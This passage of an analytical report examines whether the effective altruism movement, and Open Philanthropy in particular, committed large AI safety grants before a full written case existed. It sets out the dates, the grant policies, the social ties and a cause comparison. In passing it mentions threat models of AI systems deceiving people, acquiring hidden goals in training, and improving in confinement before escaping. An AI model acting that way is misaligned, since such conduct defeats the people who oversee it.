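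Garfinkel's example was Christiano's *What Failure Looks Like*. Robin Hanson read it as a version of the principal-agent problem, in which someone hires a doctor or a mechanic whose interests differ from their own and whose work they can't fully check. Hanson objected that nothing in the economics literature suggests that smarter agents make this problem worse. Christiano replied, and the exchange faded out. Garfinkel thought someone should at least study the literature before the movement relied on such an argument. By the time of the release, the researchers Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson had done so.

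Garfinkel roughly estimated that his probability of an existential accident had fallen about tenfold since he entered the field. In *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, a question-and-answer thread on the EA Forum after the episode's release, he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI in the next century at 0.1 to 1 percent. He thought this risk was more than enough to justify a lot of work. He would encourage a machine-learning researcher who cared about the long-run future to consider AI safety, but would not urge a biologist who was leaning toward pandemic prevention to switch.

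This advice conflicts with treating AI as the top priority for nearly everyone, but not with spending more on it. Garfinkel joked that making and marketing *The Boss Baby*, a 2017 film about a talking baby, had cost more than anyone had ever spent on long-term AI safety and governance research. He thought the field deserved at least five times the film's budget, but he had reservations about ranking AI above other serious risks, such as pandemics and nuclear war.

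The interviewer, Howie Lempel, had reviewed the proposals behind Open Philanthropy's first AI grant while he worked there. He said that after reading Garfinkel's work he "couldn't understand how I hadn't seen some of these issues before". He also admitted he had been dismissive of earlier critics of *Superintelligence* because their arguments seemed poor. Lempel was speaking years after the grant and only for himself, but he had no obvious reason to make himself look less careful than he was. His remark suggests that at least one person close to the first grant had not fully considered these objections.

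Garfinkel attributed this partly to deference. People who noticed a gap in the argument assumed that someone with more expertise had already filled it, perhaps in a document they hadn't seen. Others saw that the argument was widely accepted and inferred that it had been carefully checked. In an information cascade like this, a hundred people can endorse an argument that only two or three have examined, and each new supporter makes it look better tested.

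In the Forum thread, Garfinkel wrote that "something went wrong, epistemically", meaning in how the community formed its beliefs, but he wasn't sure what. He remembered a period when many longtermists thought AI was by far the most urgent problem and expected it to arrive soon and suddenly, though he warned that this memory might be exaggerated. One commenter remembered the period quite differently, while Rohin Shah, a safety researcher who had joined CHAI, said his experience was closer to Garfinkel's. Because these recollections are few and conflict with each other, they are weak evidence of how common such views were.

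Garfinkel's point about the order of the arguments is easier to check. He observed that people could have published many of the arguments for gradual progress more than a decade earlier, and that some people did. Machine learning had also largely displaced older methods by the time *Superintelligence* came out, so new evidence couldn't fully explain why opinions changed between about 2017 and 2020. He added that the movement might still have made roughly the right decisions, because the field was so neglected in 2017.

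### Reasons that people kept private

Garfinkel conceded in the interview that a lot of researchers' reasons were unpublished, either in their heads or in "private Google docs". A publication date therefore shows only that someone had an argument by then. If a funder made a grant in one year and published its reasons in the next, the dates alone can't show whether it found those reasons before or after it decided to make the grant.

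The commenter who disputed Garfinkel's memories also indicated roughly how far publication could lag behind private opinion. This person recalled that by the summer of 2017, staff at key organisations were already saying that something else had replaced the "Bostrom/Yudkowsky model" of AI risk. Christiano published the best-known argument against a sudden jump the following February. The commenter inferred that private opinion had shifted about a year before publication. This is a three-year-old memory about a single argument, although the commenter supported it with a post from summer 2017 in which Daniel Dewey gave his reservations about some of MIRI's research.

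If a grant and an argument are a few months apart, a year's delay in publishing the argument could make them appear in the wrong order. Such a delay could explain a gap of several years only if people had kept the argument private for much longer than this example suggests.

Private reasons could show that funders weren't acting blindly, but they wouldn't answer the criticism that outsiders couldn't check the argument. People can also misremember when they became convinced, and anyone can claim afterwards to have had good reasons, so a dated memo or email would be much better evidence than a later account.

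Private discussions were not necessarily more rigorous either. The same commenter described people in 2016 and 2017 trying to interpret brief, cryptic remarks that had reached them third-hand from some presumed authority. One rumour was that "people at OpenAI had short timelines", meaning that they expected advanced AI soon. It spread without any supporting argument, and it was unclear who these people were or how soon they meant.

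Garfinkel thought that by 2020 most established safety researchers had moved away from the main picture of risk in *Superintelligence*. He said the classic arguments no longer guided most of their research but still had an important influence on which causes and careers people in the wider community chose. If he was right, specialists had not written up their newer arguments in as much detail as the classic ones, so newcomers were basing major decisions partly on arguments that specialists no longer relied on.

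### Open Philanthropy's policies on risk and openness

In April 2016, a month before he made his public case for prioritising AI, Karnofsky (2016) explained in *Hits-based giving* how Open Philanthropy would take risks. It would value a 10 percent chance of preventing 5,000 deaths as much as the certainty of preventing 500. It would support projects with more than a 90 percent chance of failing, because a few enormous successes could make up for many failures. One of his models was the Rockefeller Foundation's agricultural research, which helped start the Green Revolution.

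Under this approach, Open Philanthropy would not require strong evidence before making a grant, since someone usually has to fund an idea generously before good evidence exists. It would not defer to experts, although Karnofsky thought it a bad sign if no experts agreed. It also did not expect to "fully justify" itself in writing, because Karnofsky feared that staff would then avoid good grants that were hard to explain. His example was macroeconomic policy, but he relied on the same kind of undocumented judgement in the AI posts he published the following month.

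To prevent this, Open Philanthropy separated its decisions from its public explanations. Staff usually recommended a grant in an internal document, which other staff rewrote for publication after decision-makers had approved the basic ideas. A public write-up therefore normally came after the decision, however good the reasons were. The internal documents would be a much better test of the charge than the public ones, since they record what staff argued before approval.

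Karnofsky accepted that the policy carried a real risk of overconfidence and an echo chamber. He lived with friends who shared his interest in effective altruism, and he thought barring friends from advising the funder would exclude some of the people whose opinions he valued most. He relied mostly on internal safeguards. Staff had to disclose relevant ties to decision-makers, look for the best counterarguments and consult colleagues without such ties.

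Open Philanthropy told outsiders less over time. In September 2016 it stopped writing up grants by default, and by August 2017 it had also stopped writing publicly about personal relationships with the organisations it funded. Its 2015 write-up had listed such ties in detail, but readers could no longer expect the same disclosure for the $3.75 million grant to MIRI in October 2017.

At a research event in June 2017, a speaker for Open Philanthropy (2017) said its main audience was major donors and that it was mostly trying to help Tuna and Moskovitz give away their fortune. Open Philanthropy was therefore explaining less in public just as it began to give much more. The speaker said 2016 was the first year in which it had recommended grants on a large scale, more than $100 million in total.

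Karnofsky's essay shows that Open Philanthropy did not require a convincing public argument before making a grant. It is unusually good evidence because he ran the funder and wrote it before the large AI grants. It also invited the obvious criticism that Open Philanthropy, which had named itself partly for its openness, was not open enough. The essay describes a general policy, so it doesn't show whether staff had a convincing private argument for any particular AI grant.

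Open Philanthropy also had a reason to make some grants before it had finished making the case for a cause. In a guide to its methods, it explained that the opportunities it found depended heavily on its willingness to fund a cause, so it sometimes had to give money to learn what was available. Like its 2015 argument for backing a range of research, this reason supports modest grants better than very large ones.

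Peter Wildeford raised a difficulty with hits-based giving in *How many hits does hits-based giving get?* (December 2016). If a funder expects most of its grants to fail, a string of failures doesn't show that it chose badly, so outsiders need some estimate of the normal success rate to tell good long shots from bad ones. Wildeford proposed a study of how often such bets succeed and offered $1,500 to get it done.

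Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has since rewritten its 2016 essay. The new version, *Hits-Based Giving*, still accepts a high risk of failure, but it now stresses clear goals and tracked forecasts, and omits the passages on echo chambers and on justifying grants in writing. The 2016 version is the better guide to how the funder approached its early AI grants.

### Drift or updating?

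When someone at the London talk asked whether justification drift was already happening, Garfinkel gave himself as an example. He had entered the field because he feared accidents, but now gave relatively more weight to instability and war. He had also met technical researchers who used to worry about a sudden intelligence explosion and now worried about accidents for reasons that didn't depend on one. He thought such changes might be sensible, but still counted them as a warning sign.

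In *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (May 2019), Tom Adamczewski traced the same change in the literature. The argument in *Superintelligence* that catastrophe is likely relies heavily on a sudden jump in AI capabilities. Without such a jump, developers could learn from smaller failures, and weaker systems would probably get caught trying to deceive people before a stronger one succeeded.

Adamczewski found that some newer arguments dropped the assumption of a sudden jump in AI capabilities but kept the concern about AI systems' goals. Others focused on misuse, war between great powers, or competition that gradually erodes human values. These arguments were generally less detailed than Bostrom's, and the harms they described were rarely existential in scale. It was often unclear which argument motivated people working in the field.

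Motives varied among the people who replied. One safety researcher was motivated most by the thought that AI will have a huge impact, so it is worth trying to make that impact good. This is close to the general argument Garfinkel had found insufficient a few months earlier. Another reader thought many people had never considered a sudden jump in AI progress likely, only likely enough to prepare for. For them, the claim that progress will probably be gradual weakens the case for AI safety work much less.

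Changing reasons can have several causes, and each would leave different evidence:

| Cause | What we would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Motivated reasoning | People give up an argument but remain just as worried |
| Updating | People's estimates of the risk change along with their arguments |
| Turnover | The new arguments come mainly from new people |
| Late publication | Old private documents already contain the "new" arguments |

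Garfinkel's own case looks like updating, since his estimate of the risk fell about tenfold. Turnover also has some support from the commenter who disagreed with his memories, who thought that few individuals had changed their minds in major ways and that younger researchers had brought different views. The commenter attributed the change to newcomers with a background in machine learning. Shah corrected part of this, saying that he and two of the others in question had moved into machine learning because they thought it was the better approach to safety.

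Someone can also reasonably become less worried about AI and still put it first. Anyone who accepted 80,000 Hours' other 2017 scores could lower their estimate of the risk as much as Garfinkel did and still rank AI above global health. Steady interest in AI is therefore weak evidence of motivated reasoning unless we also know how people's estimates changed.

In the 2020 discussion, a commenter named Sammy argued, more charitably, that the classic ideas were sound in the abstract but that people had applied them too literally to the real world. In his account, later writers kept the ideas and added the missing assumptions, much as scientists fill in a vague early theory. Garfinkel agreed that two of the central ideas, that a capable system could have almost any goal and that most goals would lead it to seek resources, were correct as usually stated. But he objected that people had treated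 them as nearly sufficient to show a high risk. On both accounts, the published argument was incomplete when people first relied on it.

### Defences of the movement's reasoning

The machine-learning researcher David Krueger liked the talk and agreed with much of it, including the need for better critics and a clearer case. He thought the warning about drift was apt because MIRI's case had come to depend more on newer arguments, such as the argument that training might produce a system with hidden goals. He found these arguments quite good but far from conclusive. But he also thought *Superintelligence* was remarkably thorough. In his view, an AI could take over without explosive growth, by improving gradually in confinement and escaping once it was superintelligent.

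His main defence was that there are many separate routes to catastrophe, so ruling out one does not refute the case. *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019), by Richard Ngo, gave this idea some support. After a conference that January, Ngo identified at least six serious arguments for prioritising AI safety and thought one could accept any of them while rejecting the rest. If six independent routes each had a 1 percent chance of causing catastrophe, the combined risk would be almost 6 percent.

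However, the total is only as good as the separate estimates, and six sketchy arguments can't replace a detailed one. Having many arguments is also weaker evidence if people looked for new ones because they already believed the conclusion. Ngo took this possibility seriously in *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety*. He welcomed individual changes of mind but thought that a shift across a whole field deserved examination. One innocent explanation he considered was that the original authors had overemphasised some of their beliefs, and only the emphasis had changed.

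Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor to Less Wrong, objected to the suggestion that nobody had noticed the flaws. He had pointed out several himself in posts and comments, and was pessimistic about AI for reasons the classic arguments didn't fully capture. Garfinkel accepted this and also credited Hanson and Katja Grace with good early critiques. Some scrutiny was therefore public, but it had surprisingly little influence on the wider community.

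The broadest defence came in a 2026 essay, *Effective altruism has very good epistemics*, by a blogger who works for the research organisation Forethought. ("Epistemics" is the movement's word for the practices that shape what a community believes.) The blogger used to wonder whether people had thought carefully enough before deciding that AI was a major existential risk, but came to trust several of the movement's leading thinkers after getting to know them. The essay describes a culture in which brilliant and careful people discuss ideas at length before making them public.

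This is first-hand evidence that private scrutiny happens, but the author has a stake in the movement's reputation and became involved only shortly before the AI boom. The essay is therefore not evidence of how carefully anyone examined the case in 2015 or 2016. Its main example of long preparation is *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill's 2022 book about longtermism, which appeared after the large early grants for AI safety.

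The author also argues that events have vindicated the movement, since it took AI and pandemics seriously when most people didn't. That is a real success, and it counts against critics who thought powerful AI was a fantasy. But Garfinkel had always accepted that AI would probably transform the world. He questioned how likely a catastrophe was and whether anyone could do much about it in advance, and AI's growing importance doesn't settle either question. One reader objected to the author's use of longtermism as an example of good reasoning, because longtermism is partly a commitment to certain values, which events can't prove right.

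During the 2020 discussion, one participant suggested that asking whether "the community" had reasoned badly was too vague. The participant thought it would be more useful to examine how people had decided on particular grants and career changes that might have been mistakes.

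## Whether commitment came before written justification

People who disagree about whether commitment came first often have different sizes of commitment and standards of argument in mind. The comparison below uses three levels of each and measures the time between them. It is this report's own calculation from the dates in the earlier sections.

### Six dates and nine gaps

The loosest definition of commitment is a first grant or a first-place ranking, whichever came earlier. Open Philanthropy met it in August 2015 with its grant to the Future of Life Institute, some months before 80,000 Hours ranked AI first.

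The next threshold is the first grant above $10 million, about 40 times Open Philanthropy's median AI grant of $257,000 (*An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*). Good Ventures' *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) dates that grant to March 2017.

The highest threshold is a tenth of the movement's money or of its most engaged members' work. According to 80,000 Hours' estimates, AI had reached both by 2019. Its share of the money reached a tenth only because of the grant to the think tank CSET, so the table uses the date of that grant, January 2019. Its share of the work may have passed a tenth earlier.

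Written justification can be judged by three standards. Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, published in July 2014, meets the lowest, a book-length argument that AI poses a risk. Karnofsky's posts of May 2016 meet the second, an argument for prioritizing AI risk that a funder or adviser published in its own name. The highest standard is a case that goes premise by premise, attaches probabilities and fits deep learning. Carlsmith's report of April 2021 is the earliest text to do all three.

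| Commitment | Book-length risk argument (July 2014) | Funder's own priority argument (May 2016) | Premise-by-premise case with probabilities (April 2021) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First grant (August 2015) | Argument first by 13 months | Commitment first by 9 months | Commitment first by 68 months |
| First grant above $10 million (March 2017) | Argument first by 32 months | Argument first by 10 months | Commitment first by 49 months |
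| A tenth of money or work (January 2019) | Argument first by 54 months | Argument first by 32 months | Commitment first by 27 months |

Four cells in the table support the charge and five contradict it. *Superintelligence* came out before every commitment, and Carlsmith's report after every one. The timing is mixed only for the funder's own argument, which Karnofsky published after the first grant but before the OpenAI grant.

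A critic can therefore say that Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to a single AI laboratory four years before anyone published a full case with probabilities. A defender can reply that a detailed book on the danger was published a year before the funder spent anything. Both are right about the dates but disagree about how much argument a given commitment needs.

The nine gaps come from only six dates, so the split of five cells to four shouldn't be read as a score. The critic's case always gets stronger as the standard of argument gets stricter, and weaker as the commitment being tested gets larger. One reasonable rule is that larger commitments need stronger arguments: a risk argument for a first grant of about $1 million, a priority argument for $30 million, and a full case with probabilities for a tenth of the movement's resources. By that rule, the movement had the argument it needed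 13 months before its first grant and 10 months before the OpenAI grant, but it committed a tenth of its resources 27 months too early.

Even that is generous to the movement in one respect, because no text through 2021 met the strict standard for a priority argument. Under that standard, the gaps in the right-hand column would be at least 76, 57 and 35 months.

### How firm the gaps are

Choosing other reasonable dates would not reverse most of the gaps. Open Philanthropy named AI as a priority in March 2015, five months before its first grant. If we count that as the first commitment, it still came 8 months after *Superintelligence* and 14 months before Karnofsky's argument. Using 80,000 Hours' April 2016 profile instead of Karnofsky's posts changes the gaps in the middle column by one month.

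For 80,000 Hours alone there is hardly a gap at all, since it published its profile and ranked AI first in the same year.

The date for a tenth of the money is less certain. Karnofsky's *Our Progress in 2017 and Plans for 2018* reports well over $100 million in grants for 2017, plus about $90 million to GiveWell's top charities. The large AI awards that year came to $33.8 million, so AI received more than a tenth of the funder's giving unless the total exceeded $338 million. If a single year's share is enough, this threshold can be dated to March 2017, which makes the bottom row identical to the one above it.

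The right-hand column depends on the requirement that a justification give probabilities. Without that requirement, the June 2019 paper by Hubinger and co-authors on how trained systems acquire unintended goals would qualify, and the gaps would shrink to 46, 27 and 5 months, the last of which is too short to mean much.

The ten-month gap before the OpenAI grant also makes the funder look better than it should, because its published argument did not cover that grant very well. In May 2016, writing for Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky warned that it could be "a long time" before the funder was recommending large amounts for AI. He expected to support academic centres, fellowships and policy analysis. He didn't argue for general support for a laboratory whose main work was making AI more capable.

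Open Philanthropy (2017) made that argument only when it announced the grant. It expected most of the benefit to come from a partnership with OpenAI, including a board seat for Karnofsky, rather than from the research it funded. It thought OpenAI would probably have far more influence than any group that worked only on safety if transformative AI arrived within 20 years. It wrote that its full thinking on why the grant was so much larger than its others would be "prohibitively difficult to communicate". A reader in early 2017 could therefore have checked the general case for AI safety, but not the case for the largest AI safety grant to date.

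### Four explanations and what each predicts

The order of events matters mainly as a clue to why the movement committed itself. At least four explanations are plausible, and they lead us to expect different things:

| Explanation | Expected order | Other evidence to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Social influence | Commitment, then arguments | Money follows personal ties, and interest survives the loss of an argument |
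| Earlier arguments | Arguments, then commitment | Doubters change their minds on reading them, and good rebuttals slow the money |
| Visible AI progress | Both rise soon after breakthroughs | People outside the movement respond too |
| Exploratory grants | Small grants, then arguments, then large grants | Early grants teach the funder something, and some recipients get no more |

Karnofsky's 2016 account of how he changed his mind is the best single piece of evidence, because he ran the funder and wrote the account before the OpenAI grant. It contains support for all four.

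Karnofsky first encountered the case for AI risk in 2007, so the argument alone can't explain why he acted in 2015. In his account for Open Philanthropy, he had believed that experts had an unpublished rebuttal, and he began to doubt this after he moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people in the field.

In June 2014, a month before *Superintelligence* appeared, he wrote that action might well be useful, "and if so I hope to make this cause a priority". The first grant came 13 months after the book, which is consistent with the explanation that arguments led to the funding. But the book's reception moved him most, as a test of whether experts had an answer.

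*Nick Beckstead Fireside Chat* (Beckstead and Wiblin, 2018) supports the same conclusion. Wiblin remarked that the movement had shifted toward existential risk since 2012 without many new arguments, and had become more confident or more willing to make an unconventional bet. Beckstead, who had taken part in the first AI grant, thought the case had been strong enough earlier and regretted not acting on it sooner. If they are right, the movement was late by its own standards. But the charge is about whether outsiders could examine the arguments, and both men were judging whether the arguments had convinced them.

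Rebuttals don't seem to have slowed funding. Open Philanthropy awarded more for AI in 2021 than in any earlier year, after the detailed criticisms of 2018 and 2019. This is weaker evidence of indifference to the criticisms than it looks, because the critics mainly attacked the idea that AI would improve in a sudden jump. Karnofsky wrote in 2016 that rapid progress could make the risks worse, but his argument didn't assume it.

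Asked what had changed, Beckstead said the main thing was that progress in AI felt more tangible. The dates partly fit this explanation. 80,000 Hours and Karnofsky published their priority arguments within two months of AlphaGo's winning match in March 2016, but the first grant came seven months before that match. If AI progress prompted that grant, it would have to be earlier work in deep learning, which Karnofsky does mention among his reasons.

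People outside the movement did respond, as this explanation predicts. Musk made his donation in January 2015, and companies began hiring safety researchers that year. But *Superintelligence* had just drawn the attention of public figures, so we can't tell whether they were reacting to the technology or to the book.

The OpenAI grant fits the social influence explanation well. Open Philanthropy disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. It also listed friendships between the two staffs as a reason to expect good communication. The disclosure does not show that these ties caused the grant. A funder looking for expert advice on AI risk in 2017 had very few people to choose from, and some of them were bound to be friends of its staff.

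Karnofsky had also come to trust the wider movement more. He wrote that he had become more inclined to assume its members had thought their arguments through, and that he would give more weight in future to ideas that attracted their attention. In the summary of his account, he explained that most causes the movement was excited about had turned out to do well on the funder's own criteria. This is some evidence of the movement's good judgment, though some of the funder's investigators came from the same circle.

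Social pressure could also push people away from AI safety. Beckstead recalled thinking that the idea was "pretty crazy" and wondering what people would say. Wiblin had been suspicious of people who argued that reducing poverty also happened to be the best way to help the long-term future, because it sounded like an excuse for changing nothing. So conformity may explain some of the delay before 2015 as well as some of the enthusiasm afterwards, which makes it hard to test with dates.

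**Exploratory grants.** This explanation best fits the nine months between the first grant and the priority argument. By early 2015 Karnofsky believed the risk was real but was unsure whether the cause was still a good one for a donor, because the publicity that had convinced him might have convinced others too. During that year his team studied the proposals sent to the Future of Life Institute, decided to fund some, and then hired Daniel Dewey to survey the field. He says these steps made the cause more appealing to him. On this account, the grant did come before the full argument for priority, but legitimately, because it was part of how his team explored the cause.

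Open Philanthropy learned less from its first grant than it would have from a good experiment. It learned that able academics would apply for such money and that a few strong ones would withdraw. But it did not expect to be able to say with confidence whether the research was succeeding, and the two major lessons it recorded, about press releases and application forms, could not have given it a reason to stop.

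Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI look more like a trial. It gave only $500,000 in 2016 because it doubted MIRI's research approach and found the work hard to judge, according to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support* (2017). It increased the amount in 2017.

The OpenAI grant does not fit the pattern. OpenAI had asked about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded by proposing $30 million in general support. It made no small grant first, and it acted ten months into a year that Karnofsky had promised to end with a review of the whole programme. It did plan yearly reviews of the grant and a fuller one after three years, and through 2021 it made OpenAI no further award above $3 million. A funder can also learn from a large grant, but $30 million is a lot to spend for that purpose.

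No single explanation covers the whole period. Exploration accounts well for 2015 but poorly for 2017, when the funder's expectations about AI progress and its confidence in people it knew both seem to have mattered.

### Why the order can't settle the motive

Even a clear gap would be weak evidence of motive, because Open Philanthropy funded much of the later writing. It supported the Future of Humanity Institute, where Toby Ord worked on *The Precipice*, and helped launch the centre that Stuart Russell ran. Cotra and Carlsmith worked at Open Philanthropy itself. So at least four of the seven texts from 2019 onwards in the earlier checklist came from the funder or from places it supported. The best-known criticism did too, since Garfinkel also worked at the Future of Humanity Institute.

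A funder would have produced more writing after it began to spend whether it had excellent private reasons in 2015 or none, so the right-hand column of the table would look much the same. However, a lack of money doesn't explain why the fullest case took until 2021. Open Philanthropy could have asked a staff member to write such a report in 2016 for a tiny fraction of the OpenAI grant.

People also publish their views after forming them, sometimes with a longer delay than readers assume. In Garfinkel's 2020 discussion thread, a commenter noted that Karnofsky had announced his change of mind in September 2016 and guessed that it had happened in the preceding months. By Karnofsky's own account, he was persuaded of the risk by early 2015, about a year and a half before the announcement. In *Thoughts on Ben Garfinkel's "How sure are we about this AI stuff?"*, Krueger wrote that he had a very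 good "internal map" of the arguments and objections, and that someone ought to write it down.

A lag of 18 months is longer than the nine months between the first grant and Karnofsky's post. It is also longer than the ten months between that post and the OpenAI grant, so the decision to seek such a grant could in principle predate the post. An 18-month lag can't explain gaps of 49 or 68 months unless somebody held a case as complete as Carlsmith's for years without releasing it, and nobody has produced a document showing that anyone did.

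Open Philanthropy's large AI awards doubled between 2017 and 2021, from $33.8 million to $68.3 million, but its total giving also grew. According to its review of 2021, it recommended over $400 million across its main areas that year, twice the minimum it had forecast. The large AI awards were at most 17 percent of that total, compared with at most 18 percent of its giving in 2017. These figures suggest that Open Philanthropy had more money in 2021 but no clearly stronger preference for AI, and that most of the change in its priorities had happened by 2017. This supports the critics by favouring an early date for the commitment.

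The usual way to test statistically which series leads is to predict each year's awards from the previous year's awards and publications, and see whether including the publications improves the prediction. The test is then repeated with awards and publications swapped.

Seven yearly totals give six usable years, and the equation has three coefficients, which leaves three degrees of freedom. To be significant at the 5 percent level, the publications would have to account for about 77 percent of the variation that the previous year's awards left unexplained. If we allow effects to take up to two years, there are five usable years and five coefficients, so the equation will generally fit perfectly whatever the data are. Monthly figures would not help much, because the record contains only about ten large awards and a similar number of important texts.

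Another weakness is that the thresholds in this report were chosen after the dates were known. A threshold of $5 million instead of $10 million would have put the first large grant in August 2016, only three months after Karnofsky's argument.

### Biosecurity and farm animals

The gaps for AI would be easier to interpret if we knew what gaps were typical for other causes. Farm animal welfare and biosecurity are the natural comparisons, since in September 2016 Karnofsky named both, along with AI, as outstanding by the same criteria. By 2019 both had also reached a tenth of the movement's money.

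The written record on farm animals was by far the longer one. Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation*, which combines a moral argument with descriptions of farm conditions, appeared in 1975, four decades before effective altruists had large sums to give. Critics could inspect those conditions themselves, even if they disputed how much a chicken's suffering matters. The hardest step, weighing animals against people, depends on values at least as much as evidence, so a longer report might not have settled it.

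Biosecurity is the closer match. Ordinary pandemics have a long history, but many longtermists worry most about an engineered pandemic that could end humanity, which has never happened. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, 2017) gives rough estimates of that risk and of the cost of reducing it. It compares reducing that risk with other biosecurity spending, not with bednets, so like Carlsmith's report it falls short of a full argument for prioritizing its cause.

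Open Philanthropy had already given $16 million to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security in January of that year. So in biosecurity too, a grant above $10 million came before a numerical case, but by months rather than the four years for AI. The gap for AI is longer partly because its standard requires the case to fit deep learning, and biosecurity has no equivalent requirement. If the standard didn't require probabilities, the gap for AI would still be more than two years.

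This comparison covers three causes and mostly one funder, and it relies on a judgement about which texts count for each cause. It suggests that the funder habitually gave before the argument was complete, and not only for AI. It also suggests the habit went further with AI, where nobody could point to a past disaster or visit a farm, and outsiders had little except the written argument to go on.
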